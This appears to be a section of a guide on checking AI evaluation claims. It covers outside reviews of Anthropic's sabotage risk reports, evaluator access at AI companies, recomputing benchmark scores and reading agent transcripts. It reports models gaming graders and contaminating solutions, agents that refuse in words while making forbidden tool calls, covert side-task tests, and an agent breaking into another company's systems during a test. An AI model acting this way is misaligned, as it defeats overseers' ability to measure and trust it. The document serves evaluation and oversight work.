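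The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR read five passages missing from the public version and asked more than two dozen questions. Anthropic had labelled four of the redactions as protecting intellectual property. METR judged that one of these four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. It also judged that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one redacted passage with little downside.

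This time Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review. It also let METR speak publicly about the review while it was under way, so outsiders would probably have noticed a veto. METR rephrased one minor point to reveal less about how training had changed between models. It reports no other redactions and says it wants future publication reviews to allow redactions but not a general veto.

Anthropic reported a high score for Opus 4.6 on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It later told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performs worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. METR gives no corrected score, and someone with only the public report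 would have had no reason to doubt the original.

METR learned through private correspondence that an automated scan for tasks that reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of the training tasks. Anthropic had people do a basic check of the unscanned tasks, which removed much of METR's concern.

Any reader could have made another discovery by comparing Anthropic's report with the model's public system card. The report relied on a staff survey in which none of 16 participants believed that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But the system card shows that five had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers only after a follow-up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

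After Anthropic revised its report, METR dropped two significant and six minor issues, as well as one that private correspondence had already settled. For a later review of another Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) published both its original and updated assessments, with an appendix on the differences. This lets readers see which criticisms led to changes, which they couldn't tell from the final version alone.

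In both sabotage reviews, METR assessed an argument Anthropic had written, using mostly Anthropic's own evidence. Readers still have to trust METR's account of files they can't see. That trust is easier to justify than trust in Anthropic's word alone, because METR disagreed in public, described its limits and got Anthropic to correct something in both reviews.

### Does outside access go deep enough?

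Casper, Ezell and colleagues made the early case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). An auditor with black-box access can only send prompts to a model and read the answers. If nothing dangerous appears, the model may be safe, or the auditor may not have found the right prompt. Casper and colleagues argued that auditors should also be able to inspect and modify the model's internals, and to see information about its training and the developer's own tests. For someone checking a score, the training data can matter most, because it may show whether the model had already seen the questions.

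Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that external testing has often come too late. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the developer may have been using earlier versions internally for months. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points to the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. The behaviour arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it. Apollo also argues that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't examine by prompting a model. Apollo was working to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it had an interest in making this case, but its point about timing holds regardless.

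The assurance a reviewer can give depends on what the reviewer has seen. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes levels of assurance, the higher of which would probably require access to the model's weights and internal activity, or permission to modify the model. It also recommends that auditors see incident reports, meeting notes and decision logs. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* uses a distinction from financial auditing between reasonable assurance, which is a high but not absolute level of confidence, and the weaker limited assurance. Below a minimum of access, an auditor can offer only limited assurance. For instance, an auditor who reads a company's policies but not its operational records can judge what the company intends to do, but not whether the policies work.

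Developers accept much of this argument but object to making the information public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, and that evaluators with deep access can share evidence and conclusions instead. This is a reasonable answer to the security problem, but it doesn't help someone who wants to recompute a score. It also makes the evaluator's independence and freedom to publish much more important.

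### What Anthropic and OpenAI now allow

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a joint risk assessment. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it gave evaluators more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluations had. In September, Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company and give them access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a commitment to work with external auditors or evaluators.

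Negotiating the terms proved harder. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish (*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, carried by CNA). Anthropic then announced three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which evaluators may challenge in public. The top tier combines similar publication rights with employee-like access. METR is in the top tier, while SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest. "Independently reviewed by an outside evaluator" could describe either arrangement, so it helps to find out which tier the evaluator is in.

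OpenAI announced its first four assessors on November 16, 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms for Apollo Research are the best documented. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the project's size and length. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, lists the grounds on which OpenAI may withhold data.

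| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Scope | Roughly the same systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Data that OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Publication | No veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices | Independent conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence |
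| Redactions | Narrowly defined, and METR can question them publicly | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo's access to staff is much narrower than an employee's. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo's team may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in the story that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. By contrast, Anthropic let the reviewers in METR's 2025 review contact employees privately.

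Apollo also can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and concludes that the programme is welcome but falls short of Altman's promise. It clearly does if "employee-like" means being able to ask a colleague a question without permission. OpenAI told NPR, in a statement included in the Boise State Public Radio story, that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

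The dismissal of three OpenAI employees in the autumn may also make staff more cautious about talking to outside evaluators. Two of the three believe OpenAI fired them over how they communicated with such evaluators, according to a CNBC report reposted as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. Whoever is right, evaluators who depend on employees to volunteer information will learn less if those employees think talking could get them fired.

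The other three assessors have different tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which the model learns by trial and error. It will set its own priorities within that run and have access to intermediate versions of the model, records of what the model did in training and tests, and monitoring data. Transluce, a research group, has the assignment closest to checking scores. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to find out how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking. Goodfire, an interpretability company, is more of a contractor than a check on OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of its findings.

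Evaluators' business ties matter too. Anthropic states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic will pay directly for an evaluation by the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on Anthropic's money, but the arrangement seems to fail the stricter standard in an open letter by a group of evaluators, that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

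### What EU law adds

All of these arrangements are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission legal powers over providers of general-purpose AI models. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. If that isn't enough, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can request access through the provider's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to fine providers that refuse.

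The Commission could use these powers to obtain the run records behind a disputed safety claim, but the Act requires it to protect trade secrets and gives journalists and independent researchers no right to see what it obtains. A business that has built its own product on a model can file a complaint with the EU's AI Office explaining why it believes the provider has broken the rules.

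## Recomputing a score from the original run records

A checker who has the run record can recompute a score without running the model again. This shows whether the tester calculated the score correctly, and often why two testers published different scores for the same model. It also takes little computing power. Masters and colleagues re-scored saved outputs from several benchmarks without a graphics processor.

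### From the record to a matching score

The checker starts with the record of the run that produced the published score and the version of the scoring code used at the time. Scoring code changes often, so Masters and colleagues noted the commit (the identifier of a saved version) for every code repository they examined. SWE-bench's run records are in its public archive of submissions. Martinez and Franch (2025) point out in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* that submitters don't have to disclose how they got their results, so a checker may be able to recompute a score without learning how the agent behind it works.

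The checker next counts the tasks in the benchmark, the attempts at each task, and how many attempts ended in a pass, a failure, an error or no answer. The four outcome counts should add up to the number of attempts the tester planned. If they don't, part of the record is missing.

A results table can have no empty cells and still not show which tasks went unanswered. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* is a set of item-level results for 134 systems on the benchmark's 500 tasks. It contains 67,000 marks, one for each system on each task. Tasks that an agent never answered are presumably marked incorrect. Readers can therefore recompute the official score from the table, but they can't tell wrong answers from missing ones.

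The checker then applies the tester's stated reporting rule and compares the result with the published score, to the last published digit. If the two differ, the checker changes one rule at a time and restores it before trying the next.

Suppose a tester gives a model three attempts at each of 100 tasks and reports an average score of 67.4% over all attempts. The record contains 186 passes, 90 failures and 24 crashes.

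| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Stated rule, with every attempt counted | 186/300 | 62.0% |
| Crashes left out | 186/276 | 67.4% |
| A task passes if most attempts succeed | 63/100 | 63.0% |
| A task passes if any attempt succeeds | 74/100 | 74.0% |

Leaving out the crashes reproduces the published score, so the tester probably left them out without saying so. The match could still be a coincidence, especially if the checker has tried many rules on a small benchmark. It helps to try the same rule on another score from the same tester. If no single change explains the whole difference, the checker has to combine changes, and the share each one explains can then depend on the order in which the checker applies them.

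Some scoring rules can't be applied to a record that contains only text. On the science test GPQA, for example, the code library simple-evals looks for a letter in the model's written answer, while lm-evaluation-harness compares the probabilities the model assigns to the answer choices. The text doesn't include those probabilities, so applying the second rule requires querying the model again.

### What scoring code does with failures

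The rule for handling failed runs is a good one to check first, because testers rarely state it. Masters and colleagues audited 50 repositories and found no failure counts beside any headline score. They searched the code for seven ways failures can silently disappear, and rated each entry from 0 (all failures visible) to 3 (a failure changes the number that a paper would cite). Eleven entries got a 3, 31 got a 2 and nine got a 1. The total is 51 because one library behaves differently on different tests and has two entries.

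The same failure can affect a score differently depending on the software. When the software can't read a judge model's reply, promptfoo gives the answer being judged a zero. FastChat, the software behind the MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena rankings, drops the item before calculating the score. If two of ten replies are unreadable and the other eight give full marks, the first method gives 80% and the second 100%.

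When simple-evals cannot parse the grader's verdict on an answer to SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, it records the answer as "not attempted". One of the library's accuracy figures covers only attempted questions, so each wrong answer recorded this way raises that figure.

UK AISI's Inspect did better than most because it shows errors on individual test items by default. But many users turn this setting off so that a few errors don't stop a long run, and Inspect then gives no count of failures by type.

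The audit doesn't show what share of published scores hide failures. Masters and colleagues picked well-known repositories by category, and 15 of the 50 are reinforcement learning libraries, whose scores are often used to guide training. Code also doesn't always show how a published score was calculated. SWE-bench got the worst rating partly because, as the auditors read its code, it removes unanswered tasks from the denominator. But the published scores of two submissions examined elsewhere in the paper count those tasks in the denominator.

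### Two GPT-4o submissions to SWE-bench Verified

Both submissions used the same version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, but ran it in different agents. SWE-agent lets the model decide what to do next, while Agentless takes it through a fixed sequence of finding the fault, writing a patch and testing it. *Agentless* (2024), the paper that introduced the second system, gives the number of solved tasks, and Masters and colleagues give the number of unanswered ones.

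| | SWE-agent | Agentless | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 116 | 194 | 78 |
| Tasks without a patch | 50 | 4 | 46 |
| Score with unanswered tasks as failures | 116/500 = 23.2% | 194/500 = 38.8% | 15.6 points |
| Score without unanswered tasks | 116/450 = 25.8% | 194/496 = 39.1% | 13.3 points |

The treatment of unanswered tasks therefore accounts for 2.3 points of the 15.6-point gap. The change helps SWE-agent much more because SWE-agent left more tasks unanswered. Most of the gap remains under either rule, so the reporting rule isn't the main reason Agentless scored higher.

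SWE-bench defines its score as "the percentage of task instances solved", so 23.2% and 38.8% are the correct figures for the leaderboard. This rule is also more useful for choosing an agent, because an agent that returns nothing leaves the bug in place. The other rule measures how often submitted patches work.

Another problem with leaving out unanswered tasks is that the agents are then scored on different tasks, SWE-agent on 450 and Agentless on 496, and the tasks that SWE-agent failed to answer may have been unusually hard. It would be fairer to compare the agents only on tasks that both answered, of which there are at least 446. Based on the totals alone, the gap on those tasks could be anywhere from 6.3 to 18.4 points, depending mainly on how many of SWE-agent's 50 unanswered tasks Agentless solved. Anyone with the item-level results could calculate the exact gap in a few minutes.

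### How far a rule can move a score

Masters and colleagues repeated this kind of exercise on other benchmarks. They kept the saved outputs fixed and changed only the reporting rule.

| Benchmark | Task | What changed | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | Test script or answer extraction | 0.6 points |
| GPQA | Science questions | Test script or answer extraction | 1.0 point |
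| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts online | Fixed matching rules or a model as judge | 4.17 points |
| τ-bench | Serving customers with software tools | Marking the final database or the tool calls | 16.9 points |
| MLE-Bench | Machine-learning competitions | Definition of a pass | 20.9 points |

On BrowseComp, four graders disagreed about 274 of 5,064 answers. On τ-bench, switching between two scoring rules changed the scores enough to reverse the order of GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One rule checks whether the customer's records end up in the right state, and the other checks which tools the agent used. An agent that reaches the right result by an unexpected route can pass the first and fail the second.

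The 20.9-point gap on MLE-Bench comes from using two definitions of a pass. The saved submissions pass 34.2% of the time if a pass means beating the median competitor, and 13.3% if it means winning a gold medal. Both figures are correct, but quoting either one as "the pass rate" leaves out the definition readers need to interpret it.

Masters and colleagues conclude that the reporting rule matters more as tasks become more complex. That is plausible, since a long task gives the tester more to decide, but these results are weak evidence for it because the experiment varied the size of the rule change along with the complexity of the task. Replacing "above the median" with "gold medal" is a much bigger change than adjusting how a script extracts a letter.

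The paper's catalogue of 37 discrepancies between reporting rules also needs careful reading. Of these, 22 concern task success, nine concern costs or tokens, and six concern timing. Only five of the 37 are labelled in the catalogue as comparing two ways of scoring the same output, and one of those five compares SWE-agent with Agentless, which are different agents with different outputs. The other four concern tokens and costs. For example, one convention gives 260,421 input tokens for a single request to an Anthropic model, while Anthropic's own accounting gives 130,213, because they treat cached text differently.

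Many of the remaining entries involve differences besides the reporting rule. Three compare prompts, which change what the model writes. A 3.1-fold timing difference comes from a controlled comparison of two training programs on identical hardware, so one program may have been faster. The catalogue is useful as a list of things to check, but it doesn't establish that the reporting rule alone caused 37 differences.

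### When a model marks the answers

If the grader is a language model, the reporting rule includes the grader, its version, its prompt and how its unreadable replies are handled. A checker who replaces the grader is still recomputing the score, because the answers of the model under test stay the same.

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) shows how much this can affect a safety score. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in each of 50 health conversations and had four models reply. A reply counted as appropriate if it acknowledged the missing information, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked for clarification. Four judge models then marked the same 200 saved replies. The table gives the share that each judge rated appropriate.

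| Judge | Replies by Claude Opus 4.8 | Replies by GPT-5.5 | Replies by Grok 4.3 | Replies by Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

GPT-5.5's rate is 0.86 when it marks its own replies and 0.64 when Gemini marks them, a difference that Afrasyab rounds to about 0.20. Changing the judge from GPT-5.5 to Gemini moves GPT-5.5 from second place to last on the same replies. Opus comes first with every judge, so only some conclusions depend on which judge is used.

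GPT-5.5 was the most lenient judge overall, and adjusting for leniency shrinks its advantage from marking itself from 0.16 to about 0.10. With so few conversations, the remaining advantage could be chance. Across all four models, Afrasyab found that judges tended to favour their own provider, with a p-value of 0.04. The test compares the actual pairing of judges and models with all 24 possible pairings, so 0.04 is the lowest value it could have produced. Together, these results are weak evidence of self-preference.

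Changing the judge shows that a score depends on the judge, but not which judge is right. To test the judges' accuracy, Afrasyab asked two independent clinicians to mark 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written them. One clinician considered 52% of the replies appropriate and the other 70%. The four judges ranged from 66% to 84% on the same replies. All four were more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other. The clinicians disagreed on 13 of the 50 replies, so part of the problem is that the standard is unclear.

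Using several judges made the order of the models more stable. When Afrasyab averaged the panel's verdicts, removing any one judge left the order unchanged. But using several judges didn't clearly bring the results closer to the clinicians'. The stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the 31 replies that all four judges had approved.

A checker should first recompute the score from the original judge's saved verdicts to test the arithmetic. The checker should then have a different judge mark the saved answers, to test how much the result depends on the judge. The second judge should preferably come from a company that didn't make the model under test.

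Conventional grading software needs checking too. SWE-bench runs tests on each patch, then uses a small program called a parser to work out from the logs which tests passed. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) wrote an improved parser and used it to find annotation errors in 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. An annotation error doesn't necessarily change any agent's result, but two people who recompute a score with different parsers may get different scores, so the parser's version should be recorded.

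### Rollout cards and drops manifests

Much of this work is reconstructing what the tester did. Masters and colleagues propose that testers instead publish a rollout card. A rollout is one attempt by an agent at a task, and the card is a bundle of files with four main parts.

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Rollout record | The task, the agent's actions, the responses of its environment, the files it produced, timing, failures and final status |
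| List of reporting rules | The name, version and settings of every rule behind a published score |
| Drops manifest | For each rule, the fields and rows it used, what it filtered out and which details it merged |
| Release information | Redactions, access conditions and licences |

The drops manifest is the most useful part for recomputing a score. In the SWE-bench case, it would show whether the rule had excluded SWE-agent's 50 unanswered tasks. The reference software can fill in some of the manifest automatically by logging which data a scoring script reads. The tester still has to describe any loss of meaning, such as a score no longer showing how long the agent took.

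The format also makes later changes visible. A correction appears as a new entry, and the old entry stays in place. The card also contains hashes, short codes computed from the files, which readers can use to check whether anyone has altered the files.

Researchers can use complete records to answer questions that the original tester didn't ask. The original measure for MAESTRO, a collection of runs by teams of agents, was whether each run succeeded. Masters and colleagues found from the records that the median failed run had used 78,523 tokens, compared with 11,586 for the median successful one. Harder tasks may both take longer and fail more often, so this doesn't show that the extra work caused the failures. They also reanalysed GAP, a safety benchmark, to look for forbidden actions that the models' written replies didn't reveal.

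Masters and colleagues released the first 21 cards, of which 11 contain full step-by-step records. The cards for SWE-bench and MLE-Bench contain submissions and verdicts, which are enough to re-score the submissions but not to see how the agents worked. Masters and colleagues acknowledge that a card can't stop a tester from choosing which results to report. For example, a developer could run a test five times and publish a flawless card for only the best run.

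### What to report when records are incomplete

When some results are missing, the checker can't recover the exact score, but can still work out the lowest and highest values it could have. The lowest assumes that every missing result was a failure, and the highest that every one was a pass:

lowest = known passes / all tasks

highest = (known passes + missing results) / all tasks

If the results for the tasks without a patch in the SWE-bench example (50 for SWE-agent and 4 for Agentless) had been lost, SWE-agent's score would lie between 23.2% and 33.2%, and Agentless's between 38.8% and 39.6%. The checker could still say that Agentless had solved more tasks, but the gap could be anywhere from 5.6 to 16.4 percentage points.

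In reality the agents didn't submit patches for those tasks, and SWE-bench counts them as unsolved, so the official scores need no range. A range would be needed if the records had been lost, because the checker wouldn't know whether the agents had solved the tasks. Dividing by the remaining tasks would be risky then too, because it assumes that the lost results would have looked like the others, and crashes and time limits tend to affect long, difficult tasks more than easy ones.

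When the reporting rule is unknown, the checker likewise calculates the score under each plausible rule and reports all the results, as METR did with its three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol. These ranges don't include sampling error, which needs a separate estimate. If a range is too wide to support the published claim, the checker reports that, because picking the midpoint would conceal it.

Afrasyab's table covers 50 replies per model, so every rate should be an even number of hundredths, but the rate Grok gave GPT-5.5 is 0.67. According to a note, a safety filter blocked Grok from marking two of the 200 replies, and Afrasyab left them out. The 0.67 could therefore be either 33 out of 49 or 32 out of 48. If Grok had marked all 50 replies, GPT-5.5's rate would be between 0.64 and 0.68, still well below the 0.86 it gave itself.

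## Reading the transcripts to see whether a result is valid

A score can be correct under its reporting rule and still misrepresent the model. It may be too high because the model found the answer instead of working it out, or satisfied the grader without doing the task. It may be too low because a faulty test rejected a good solution. The model may also have done something unsafe where the grader didn't look. A checker can't detect these problems from the marks alone and has to read the transcripts.

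### How CAISI searches for cheating

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched its archive of agent tests for undeserved passes. In *Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations* (2025), Hamin and Edelman of CAISI describe two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the model obtains information that improperly reveals the solution, and in grader gaming, it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring. They define cheating by its effect on the measurement, not by the model's intentions. In some cases, CAISI's instructions hadn't prohibited what the model did.

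CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it built a tool in which language models read them first. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) lists what each reviewing model receives:

- a scoring guide for the benchmark, with a category for each known way of cheating, a category for anything else, and examples of what does and doesn't count
- the transcript, including the instructions, the model's messages, its tool calls and the responses
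- the original mark and information about the intended solution

CAISI added the mark because reviewing models had trouble determining from the transcript whether the evaluated model had passed. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that reviewers were also much more reliable when given the intended solution.

For each category that applies, a reviewer gives a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages, so that a person can find the passage quickly. A separate flag marks cheating that led directly to a pass. The tool then averages the confidence scores of several reviewers (three in CAISI's diagram), and CAISI reports cases that average at least 5. Averaging reduces the effect of one reviewer's occasional mistakes, but it can also hide a case that only one reviewer noticed. For example, CAISI would not report a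 case with scores of 10, 2 and 2, which average 4.7.

People confirmed each case of successful cheating before CAISI published these rates:

| Benchmark | What the model did | Share of all logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Found an answer or walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without a real fix | 0.2% |
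| CVE-Bench, internal version (known software flaws) | Caused the required effect without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

The rates are lower bounds because human review removed false alarms but didn't find cases the tool had missed. They are also percentages of all attempts, including failed ones. If the models had passed a quarter of their CVE-Bench attempts, 4.8% of all attempts would equal almost a fifth of the successful ones.

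Pooling results across models hides differences between them. CAISI examined one run by each of five models on 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The only passes without a real fix were five by OpenAI's o4-mini, and they raised its score by one percentage point.

Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. Every model that CAISI tested on Cybench tried to guess the answer to at least one puzzle, and none succeeded. In Britain, AISI found that every model it analysed tried to cheat in some cyber tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI's analysis counts attempts, so this rate isn't comparable with CAISI's rates of successful cheating. A checker can learn about a model's behaviour from any attempt to cheat, though only successful attempts inflate its score.

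Transcripts can also reveal differences in test conditions. CAISI read other testers' published SWE-bench transcripts and discovered that those testers had run the benchmark without internet access, while its own agents had been online.

### False alarms and misses

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, measured how often such tools are wrong. They used GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as scanners, which search transcripts for a particular problem, and compared their results with human graders' verdicts. The table shows the share of flawed transcripts that each scanner caught and the share of its flags that the graders confirmed.

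| Flaw | GPT-5.4: caught | GPT-5.4: flags confirmed | Sonnet 4.6: caught | Sonnet 4.6: flags confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model could get at the answer | 70% | 39% | 42% | 62% |
| Task easy to guess | 93% | 62% | 44% | 69% |
| Answer format unclear | 25% | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| Tools or environment broken | 74% | 16% | 17% | 12% |

The scanners were worst at detecting broken tools, where most flags were false alarms. Commands often fail in ordinary agent work, and you need to know the benchmark to tell which failures matter. CORE-Bench, for example, leaves software uninstalled because setting it up is part of the task, but the GPT-5.4 scanner often reported this as a fault.

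These percentages are rough. The graders confirmed only ten transcripts with broken tools, so GPT-5.4's true catch rate for that flaw could be anywhere from 42% to 100%. The graders could also see the scanners' output, which may have influenced their verdicts. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), a guide by researchers at UK AISI, CAISI, METR and elsewhere, recommends hiding such output from graders.

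Scanners can do far better when the behaviour is easy to define. In the guide's worked example, a scanner sorted refusals into four categories with 99.0% accuracy in a 400-sample validation. Refusals matter because they usually count as failures, which can make an unwilling model look incapable. Mohl and colleagues cite *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (Wynne and Ududec, 2025), a review of 6,390 transcripts in which one model refused roughly 30% of its tasks.

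Using two scanners helps, but the checker has to choose between fewer misses and fewer false alarms. When Mohl and colleagues accepted a flag from either scanner, they caught 75% of the cases where the model could get at the answer, but only 37% of the flags were right. When they averaged the two scanners' severity ratings, they caught 39% of the cases, and 64% of the flags were right. Accepting more false alarms makes sense if people will read every flagged transcript anyway. CAISI likewise started with "overzealous" reviewers and refined the rules later.

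### Choosing which transcripts to read

A checker who can't read every transcript should start with the suspicious ones. Dubois and colleagues suggest checking successful runs with very few steps, runs that hit a limit or a tool error, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. This is a good way to find problems, but it can't show how common they are, because the selection favours unusual runs.

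To estimate how common a problem is, the checker needs a random sample. If the sample contains no cases, this formula shows how reassuring that is:

chance of finding nothing = (1 − rate of the problem × share of cases the reader catches)^(number of transcripts)

Mohl and colleagues calculate that ruling out a rate of 5% or more takes about 75 transcripts if people read them and about 120 if a scanner does, assuming that people catch 80% of cases and scanners 50%. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of finding no cases would be slightly under 5% for each sample.

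Rare problems require much larger samples. If cheating occurred in 0.3% of runs, as CAISI found on Cybench, a person reading 75 transcripts would have an 84% chance of finding no cheating. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 1,250 transcripts. The formula treats the transcripts as independent, but several models exploited the same few loopholes on CVE-Bench. The sample should therefore cover many tasks, since a hundred runs of one task might not reveal a loophole in another.

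If a scanner has already labelled all the transcripts, the checker can sample the flagged and unflagged ones separately. Suppose it flags 100 of 1,000 transcripts. The checker reads 25 flagged ones and finds 15 real cases, then reads 25 unflagged ones and finds one. Each flagged transcript in the sample represents 4, and each unflagged one represents 36, so the estimate is 15 × 4 + 1 × 36 = 96 cases, or 9.6%. Dividing the 16 cases by the 50 transcripts read would give 32%, which is far too high because half the sample came from the flagged group. A single unflagged transcript accounts for 36 of the 96 estimated cases, so the checker should read more unflagged ones before publishing a rate. Mohl and colleagues suggest reading about 200 transcripts for a reasonably precise estimate.

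### Safe words and forbidden actions

Reading only a model's final answer can miss unsafe behaviour. Masters and colleagues reanalysed GAP, which tests agents that can use software tools. For the 4,855 responses in the released data whose text the grader had judged safe, they checked the label for the tool calls in the same run. In 1,002 of them (20.6%), the agent had made a forbidden call. The text visibly refused the harmful request in 997 of these cases, and it didn't reveal forbidden content in any of them.

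So if "safe" means safe in both words and actions, only 3,853 of the 4,855 responses qualify, or 79.4%. The other 20.6% is a share of the responses with safe text, so it isn't the rate of forbidden calls across all GAP responses. It also measures forbidden calls rather than harm. Masters and colleagues used the existing labels, so a checker who doubts the figure should read some of the 1,002 transcripts to see whether the calls broke the rules.

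Masters and colleagues present this as a new analysis, but the GAP paper's own title states that text safety "does not transfer to tool-call safety". The error arises when someone quotes the text score alone as the agent's safety score.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

SWE-bench Verified grades a model's code with tests the model can't see, and some of those tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because the company's model o3 hadn't solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team verified any issue they raised.

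| Finding | Problems | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular implementation | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features the description doesn't mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other flaws | 7 | 5.1% |
| Total flawed | 82 | 59.4% |

OpenAI gives only the percentages, but with 138 problems they correspond to these counts. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because problems that a good model keeps failing are more likely to be faulty. The audit shows that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4%, are flawed. A model that failed all of those and solved everything else would score 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the 80.9% that OpenAI cites as the best result at the time.

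Some models passed flawed problems anyway, which is suspicious. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one transcript, the model's reasoning referred to a later version of the software, and it correctly guessed a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for certain tasks, so the training data for all three included some of the benchmark. Faulty tests lowered scores and memorised answers raised them, and there is no reason to think the two effects cancel out for any particular model.

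OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later audited that one too, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken.

### One model, three time horizons

METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, mentioned earlier, show how much can depend on what a tester does after finding cheating. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task disallowed. Here are the estimates with their confidence intervals:

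| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, because it might have solved the task properly without the shortcut. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts removes long tasks, which matter most for a model at this level. The 71-hour figure is therefore not a sensible compromise just because it lies in the middle.

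The result also depends on how well METR detected cheating, since any cheating it missed counted as a success under all three rules. METR adds that the wording of the prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. It used other evidence, benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, to conclude that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art.

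### Reporting the original and adjusted scores

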